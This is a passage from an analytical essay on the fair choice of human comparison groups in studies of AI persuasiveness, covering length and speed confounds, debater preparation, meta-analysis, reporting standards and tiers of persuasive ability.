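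A direct test would vary the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, shows how difficult this is. In one condition the AI had to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, and its messages contained more claims for their length than ordinary ones, as the slowed AI's did. In another it had to avoid facts, but the conversations averaged 829 words and still contained about seven claims, compared with 33 in a condition built around facts. The instructions for the fact-free condition also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, so a weaker result there could not be attributed to the missing facts alone.

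### Length without the clock

Speed gives the AI no advantage in one-off texts, because the reader never sees how long the writer took. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared paragraphs of similar requested length. British crowdworkers wrote at least 100 words explaining their opinion on a political proposal. An AI then wrote 100 to 150 words from the same person's bullet points, and the person could edit the result.

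Among 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. Readers in the main study had also rated AI-assisted text 23.4 points more informative, again on a 100-point scale. So AI can apparently make better use of a similar amount of space, at least compared with ordinary people.

The human comparison was weak, though, because the writers were explaining their views and were neither asked to persuade anyone nor rewarded for doing so. The researchers also left out pairs in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, which may have removed some of the best human texts. From the rest, they chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. AI's advantage was 2.87 points in the first set and not significant in the second, so the overall figure averages two extremes and may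 not describe a typical pair.

There is little evidence that longer texts persuade people better. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that arguments became more persuasive when the researchers let a model write more, but the readers were also AI models. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which tested a chatbot on about 400 people, the length of its answers did not predict how persuasive they were. But length varied with the features the researchers were testing, such as how far the chatbot tailored its answers, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. Neither result is much help in judging the effect of a sixfold difference in length like the one between the AI and the debaters.

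### A confound or part of the capability?

One reasonable way to treat the AI's length and speed is as confounds, differences that could explain the result even if the AI is no better at arguing. Someone measuring skill would want to remove them, for example by setting a word target, as researchers did for GPT-4 when it competed with the political consultants.

The other option is to count speed, length and effort as part of what the AI can do. Clark took this view, calling the limits "artificial constraints". A campaign's chatbot will not wait 92 seconds before answering, and nobody deciding whether to buy a translation program would first slow it to a human translator's typing speed.

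The two views answer different questions, and the second experiment has a result for each:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI persuade better with similar words and time? | Slowed AI and coached debaters | No detectable difference |
| Does talking to AI shift people more than talking to an expert? | Unrestricted AI and coached debaters | AI leads by 4.1 pp |
| How much do length and speed together add? | Unrestricted and slowed AI | 4.2 pp |

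Testing a slowed AI also has a practical use, even if the limits are artificial. An influence operation running fake accounts on a messaging app would give itself away by sending 294 words in under a second, so it would have to write briefly and wait before replying. Persuadees did find the slowed AI more human. Its tie with coached debaters is therefore the relevant result for such an operation, and it is alarming. The limits apply only within a conversation, so the operation could still run thousands of conversations at once, while each debater can hold only one and costs £30 an hour before bonuses.

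Equal pace doesn't isolate skill either. The limits slowed the AI's typing, but they also kept it from using most of the facts it could recall. A debater who could type 294 words in a second would still need to know enough to fill the reply. To separate the effects of typing speed and knowledge, researchers could let debaters prepare long replies to common objections and send them instantly. If the debaters then caught up with the AI, typing speed would have been their main obstacle.

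Some of the AI's speed also comes from not checking what it writes. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 19% of the AI's claims inaccurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of that work, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. In the 2026 chats, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A debater who stops to check a figure therefore loses time without scoring higher on persuasion.

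### Thirteen thousand hours of practice

The slowed AI kept the same preparation. Its instructions came from the 2025 experiments with almost 77,000 people, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the software randomly gave the model one of eight strategies. These included storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on listening and sharing experiences). One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

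The most effective strategy, providing facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 percentage points (pp), compared with 8.34 pp for the simple instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Picking the best of eight strategies can inflate its score, but the inflation must be small here, because the best strategy's advantage over the simple instruction had an interval of only 1.84 to 2.75 pp and the runner-up's advantage was 1.37 pp.

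The models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in those experiments, averaging nine minutes each, which amounts to over 13,000 hours of scored practice. Before the first experiment, the 56 debaters had about 84 hours of unscored practice in total.

| Preparation | Debaters | Coached debaters | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the issues | 21 days | About 6 weeks | None needed |
| Paid preparation per person | About 8 hours | About 16 hours | Not applicable |
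| Live practice | About 5 conversations each | About 25 each | 91,000 in total, by mostly older models |
| Feedback on persuasiveness | None | Results of their own conversations | Average results of eight strategies |
| Strategy | Their own choice | Their own choice, after seeing the AI's instructions | The best of the eight |

Comparing hours makes the imbalance look larger than it was, because all that practice gave the AI only a short instruction to use facts and evidence. Anyone could have given the debaters the same advice in a minute, and competitive debaters probably argue that way already. However, the debaters' eight hours of research on ten issues came to only 48 minutes per issue, so they had far less material to draw on than the AI did.

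The debaters saw the AI's instructions during coaching, which took two four-hour sessions. Their claims per conversation then rose by 54%, but only from about three to fewer than five, and their persuasiveness barely changed. The best strategy for a fast writer may work poorly for a slow one, and nobody has run a similarly large search for what works best for people typing at 34 words a minute.

It is also uncertain how much the instructions helped the AI. If they added 2.3 pp, as in 2025, they account for half of its 4.6 pp lead over uncoached debaters. But *Benchmarking* tested the same information strategy on newer models and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 pp and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. One of the models in the 2026 chats was GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series as GPT-5, so the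 instructions may even have made that model less persuasive.

A much smaller experiment, described by its researchers in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), gave human persuaders and GPT-4 the same general tips on persuasion. The 33 participants pretended to be considering a lifestyle change, such as going vegan or buying an electric car, and found GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote more and made more arguments, while the human persuaders were better at asking questions. With so few participants, all of them playing a part, this is weak evidence about who persuades better, but it shows that humans and AI can write very different amounts even when given the same advice.

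## What a fair human comparison group should be

Researchers have tested AI against Reddit hobbyists, Democratic consultants and debating champions, with very different pay, time limits and rules. The table lists the main contests. Its last five rows come from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Humans (AI, year) | How chosen | Pay | Preparation | Length rule | Discarded: human side / AI side | Verdict |
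|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Claude 3 Opus, 2024) | Took the task, drew a claim at random | Bonus for the best | None reported | About 250 words each | None / none | No significant difference |
| 8 political consultants (GPT-4, 2023) | By job, all Democrats | Not reported | Not reported | Under 200 words; GPT-4 aimed for 187 | None reported / none | AI ahead by 2–3 pp, mostly on right-leaning messages |
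| Campaign advertisements (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | Real advertisements | Not reported | Normal production | 30–60 seconds of video; no limit on the chat | Unknown / trial prompts | Advertisements level or slightly ahead |
| 354 quiz persuaders (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | Random assignment | £5, plus £10 for the top 50 | None | 2–3 minutes per question | None / none | AI ahead by 7.6 points |
| 16 students, then 164 crowdworkers (GPT-4.5, 2026) | By training, then open recruitment | Crowdworkers: $1, plus $10 for the top ten | None reported | 280 characters | None reported / none reported | AI ahead both times |
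| Reddit replies (OpenAI's models, 2024–25) | Unclear | None | Own practice | None reported | Unclear / none reported | AI reply rated higher in 80–90% of pairs |
| Reddit users (three models, 2024–25) | At least 30 comments in a year | None | Own practice | None reported | None / 15 of 16 drafts | AI ahead, 9–18% of comments earning deltas against 2.7% |
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top 10% | None | None | None / 7 of 8 strategies | AI ahead by 8.2 pp |
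| 87 tournament winners | Top tenth of 1,154 | £24 an hour, plus prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | None | 9 in 10 entrants / 7 of 8 strategies | AI ahead by 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Competition record | £30 an hour, same prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' research | None | None / 7 of 8 strategies | AI ahead by 4.6 pp |
| 43 coached debaters | Returned from the 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes | 16 hours in total, with feedback | Slowed AI matched to debaters | None / 7 of 8 strategies | Level with the slowed AI, 4.1 pp behind the usual one |
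| 19 canvassers | One fundraising firm | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | None | None / 7 of 8 strategies | AI ahead by 5.9 pp |

The contests had little in common except that the persuaders were always strangers to the people they were trying to persuade and, apart from the advertisements, worked alone and in writing.

The AI models also improved as the opponents got stronger. Claude 3 Opus tied with crowdworkers in 2024, and by 2026 newer models were beating elite debaters. We can't use those two results to measure how much more persuasive debaters are than crowdworkers, because the AI and the format changed as well. Measuring that requires testing the same models against several groups under the same rules, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with laypeople, tournament winners and debaters in a single experiment.

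Researchers could separate the two changes more cheaply with written messages. The consultants' 18 messages are public, so researchers could show them to new readers alongside GPT-4's original messages and some by a current model. Opinion on vaccine mandates may have shifted since 2023, but researchers would test all three sets on the same readers.

### What an average over opponents can hide

The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (*g* = 0.02), but results varied across studies far more than chance would produce (*I*² = 76%). It pooled studies that compared AI with crowdworkers, paid quiz persuaders, health-agency posts, covert propaganda and campaign videos. If AI beat the weak opponents and lost to the strong ones, the average could be near zero even though none of the individual results were close.

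The researchers also fitted a model that accounted for the AI, the format and the subject together. In it, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did 0.22 standard deviations better against humans than the GPT-4 models did, while the Claude 3 models did 0.24 worse than the GPT-4 models. It would be odd if OpenAI's older models were more persuasive than its newer ones.

Differences between the human opponents may explain this. Two of the three Claude results compared the model with videos, one of which researchers had picked because it had already persuaded people well. Two of the five GPT-3 results came from a study that used the CDC's short vaccine posts, some of which were partly informational. The analysis had no variable for the strength of the human side, so a model that faced weak opponents would look persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the statistical model may overfit, since it estimates six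 numbers from 12 results. A later meta-analysis would be more useful if studies recorded who the humans were, how much they were paid and how much they prepared, though it would also need many more studies.

### Choosing the opponent to suit the question

Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the 2026 experiments, likens choosing a comparison group to choosing the control in a drug trial. A drug can look effective against a placebo but useless against the treatment patients already get. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that no comparison is correct in itself, because each suits a different goal.

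To find out whether AI could replace its writers, a campaign should test it against those writers doing their normal job, in their usual team, for their own side, with time to draft and test. The AI should get the same brief, budget and deadline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes a similar point about AI in general, that testing separate abilities can't replace testing a system in the work someone wants it to do. In the consultants' contest, by contrast, the consultants worked alone in an unfamiliar format and often argued against their own party.

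Testing whether AI exceeds all humans requires the best people available, retested on new persuadees. Beating 99% of a sample isn't enough, because even a representative sample probably misses the most persuasive people. Beating the sample's top scorer is a stricter test, but as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes, the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

Hackenburg and colleagues re-estimated all 318 individual effects without pulling them towards the group average, and three were significantly larger than the AI's at the 5% level. If all 318 persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed that test by luck alone. The three results are therefore no evidence that anyone beat the AI, though only a retest could show whether those three persuaders were merely lucky.

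**Is AI more skilled, word for word?** To test this, researchers need to match length and time, and give both sides similar access to their material. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine*, recommend limiting how much participants have to remember, because a test that relies on fallible human memory can make people look worse than they are. Because of the ban on pasting, even the contest with the slowed AI may have tested the debaters' recall as well as their skill.

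*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats response speed as an important part of performance that should be measured separately. Researchers can do this and still match response speed between AI and humans, provided they report both results, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

A study of how AI persuasion will affect society should compare AI with whatever people would otherwise have read or heard, which may be a leaflet, an advertisement, a canvasser or nothing. Tappin reads the evidence as showing that recent chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with nothing and a smaller one compared with written text, while results against video advertisements are mixed.

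Social impact also depends on how many people take part:

average shift in the target population = share who take part × average shift among them

Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 percentage points but only 1% of those invited will talk to it, while an advertisement moves people by 1 point and half of its target audience watches. The chatbot shifts the target population by 0.1 points and the advertisement shifts it by 0.5. But in a study that paid everyone to take part, the chatbot would have the larger effect.

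For lasting influence, the later measurement matters more than the one taken on the day of the chat. In the September 2026 follow-up to the political chats, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. The lasting change from an AI chat is therefore about 1.9 points if the chat replaces no persuasion at all, and about 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4) if it replaces a chat with one of these human persuaders. Researchers still know little about what such chats would replace.

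### What published guidance asks for

Most guidance on human baselines comes from other kinds of AI test, where reporting is often poor. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly for AI that interprets images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated how much time the people had. Cowley and colleagues describe a claim, based on a single human annotator, that AI had surpassed human performance at classifying images.

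*STREAM (ChemBio)* has some of the most detailed requirements. At a minimum, a report must give the number of human participants, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they were allowed. For full credit, it must also describe how the researchers recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the AI's. Most of this applies directly to persuasion.

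Applied to two of the contests, the main requirements give this:

| Requirement | Political consultants | Elite debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of persuaders | 8, writing 18 messages | 56, holding 1,030 conversations |
| Qualifications | Work in political messaging; years not reported | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition; 8.9 years' experience on average |
| Recruitment bias disclosed | Yes, all Democrats | Yes, and they chose the issues |
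| Pay | Not reported | Hourly rate, prizes and average bonus |
| Preparation and practice | Not reported | Notice, research and practice hours |
| Equal selection on both sides | Roughly, with untested messages from both | No, the AI used the best of eight tested strategies |
| Margin of error covers differences between persuaders or their messages | No | Yes |
| Comparison registered in advance | Not for GPT-4 without role-play | Yes |
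| Texts open to outsiders | All 18 messages | 24 example conversations across all four experiments |

The debaters' contest is much better reported and gave its human side a better chance. Its main weakness is that only the AI benefited from earlier tests of what works. Outsiders also can't read most of the conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute does not share transcripts, which often contain personal data and could be used to train persuasive AI. The consultants' contest did better on both points, but a reader can't tell how much effort its human side made. Asking persuaders afterwards how hard they tried, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* does in one of its examples, would take almost no extra work.

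If researchers can't give the humans and the AI the same number of attempts and the same judge, they can report average and selected results separately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better tools, more resources and the best of five attempts. A human score of 55% would be higher than the first result but lower than the second.

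*TasteVal* gave its human experts the same computing power, time and AI coding assistant as the AI systems they were compared with, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A persuasion test could likewise give human and AI persuaders the same fact sheet and search tool.

A fair test also needs enough persuaders, which is easy to forget when thousands of persuadees are taking part. The standard error of a human group's average has two parts:

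standard error = √(spread² / persuaders + noise² / conversations)

Take a spread between persuaders of 2 pp and noise of 20 pp from one conversation to the next, the values used earlier for the tournament:

| Persuaders | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.95 pp |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.73 pp |
| 56 | 1,000 | 0.69 pp |

Recruiting 48 more persuaders improves precision slightly more than holding 9,000 more conversations. If the spread among persuaders were only 0.7 percentage points, recruiting more of them would add little precision, but researchers can't know the spread before they start.

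The people reading the human and AI arguments have to be comparable too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* notes that in Anthropic's 2024 test, readers of human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once than readers of AI arguments. Repeat participants may change their ratings more or less readily than newcomers, which could have shifted the result in either direction. The paper also objects that Anthropic compared averages across all claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments on each claim. That probably mattered less, because every claim had three human arguments and four by each model, so difficult claims counted about equally for both sides.

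### Forethought's four tiers

In October 2026, Linch proposed a scale of persuasive ability for Forethought, a research organisation:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales.
3. The best humans, such as top comedians at comedy or Henry Kissinger at diplomacy.
4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than those people in several important ways.

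The experiments suggest that current AI is at or above the second tier. Linch puts it between the first and second tiers because of a broad definition of persuasion and the lack of visible effects in the world. That definition includes inventing ideologies and changing what a whole society takes for granted, which no contest in the table tested.

The first reason is sound. Canvassers typing about pension policy were not doing their usual work, so beating them doesn't quite put AI on the second tier. The second reason is weaker, because AI could be highly persuasive and still have little visible effect if few organisations use it or few people will talk to it. Linch's rating therefore seems to reflect AI's present influence at least as much as its skill.

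GPT-4o scored around the 78th percentile in OpenAI's Reddit test and AI reached the 98th in the Zurich one, but the two percentiles measure different things. The gap between them is therefore poor evidence that experiments understate what AI can do, though Linch also gives it as one reason to think they may.

*Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta* measures tiers of human expertise in technical and scientific subjects. It scores the average person at 0.55, a domain expert at 2.54, a committee of experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in its database, scored 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. The gap between an expert and a top performer is as large as the gap between an average person and an expert.

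Nobody has built such a scale for persuasion, and the existing contests couldn't supply one because they used different tasks and measures. They also didn't include a team of persuaders who share research and check each other's replies. Such a team would be a natural group to add, since campaigns write in teams.

### Do stronger opponents move the goalposts?

After AI persuaded people better than crowdworkers did, researchers compared it with tournament winners and then debaters, and critics now ask how it would compare with salespeople and politicians. A frustrated reader could complain that critics will ask for another comparison group whatever the result.

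Critics can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts if they change what an old result meant. An example would be a critic who says that beating debaters would prove AI is more persuasive than experts, then says after the debaters lose that they were never real experts. Testing AI against a new group to answer a new question is different, because it leaves the old result intact. The finding that AI out-persuades random laypeople in text chats still stands, whatever happens against politicians.

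Before collecting data, researchers can name the human comparison group, the smallest difference in persuasiveness that would matter, and the conclusion they would draw from each result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends this kind of advance commitment for dangerous abilities because AI companies have an incentive to reinterpret unfavorable results. Without it, a company whose model proved more persuasive than average people could then announce that only beating the best human persuaders would count as a risk.

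It also helps to include a human comparison group from earlier tests in each new one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that when developers compare each model only with other models, there can be a "ratcheting" effect, in which the whole field becomes dangerous while every model looks normal beside its rivals. Using ever stronger human opponents could similarly hide how far AI has moved ahead of ordinary people. If AI had faced only debaters in 2026, readers would have seen a lead of 4.6 pp and might not have realized that it led ordinary people by 8.2 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by including random laypeople.

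Some decisions don't depend on whether AI is more persuasive than humans. The AI in the 2026 chats moved people by about 12.9 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation, and stronger human persuaders in the study would not have reduced that effect. Someone planning a scam or a covert influence campaign only needs AI that works and costs less than hiring people, so a regulator worried about misuse shouldn't wait for AI to outperform the best human persuaders.
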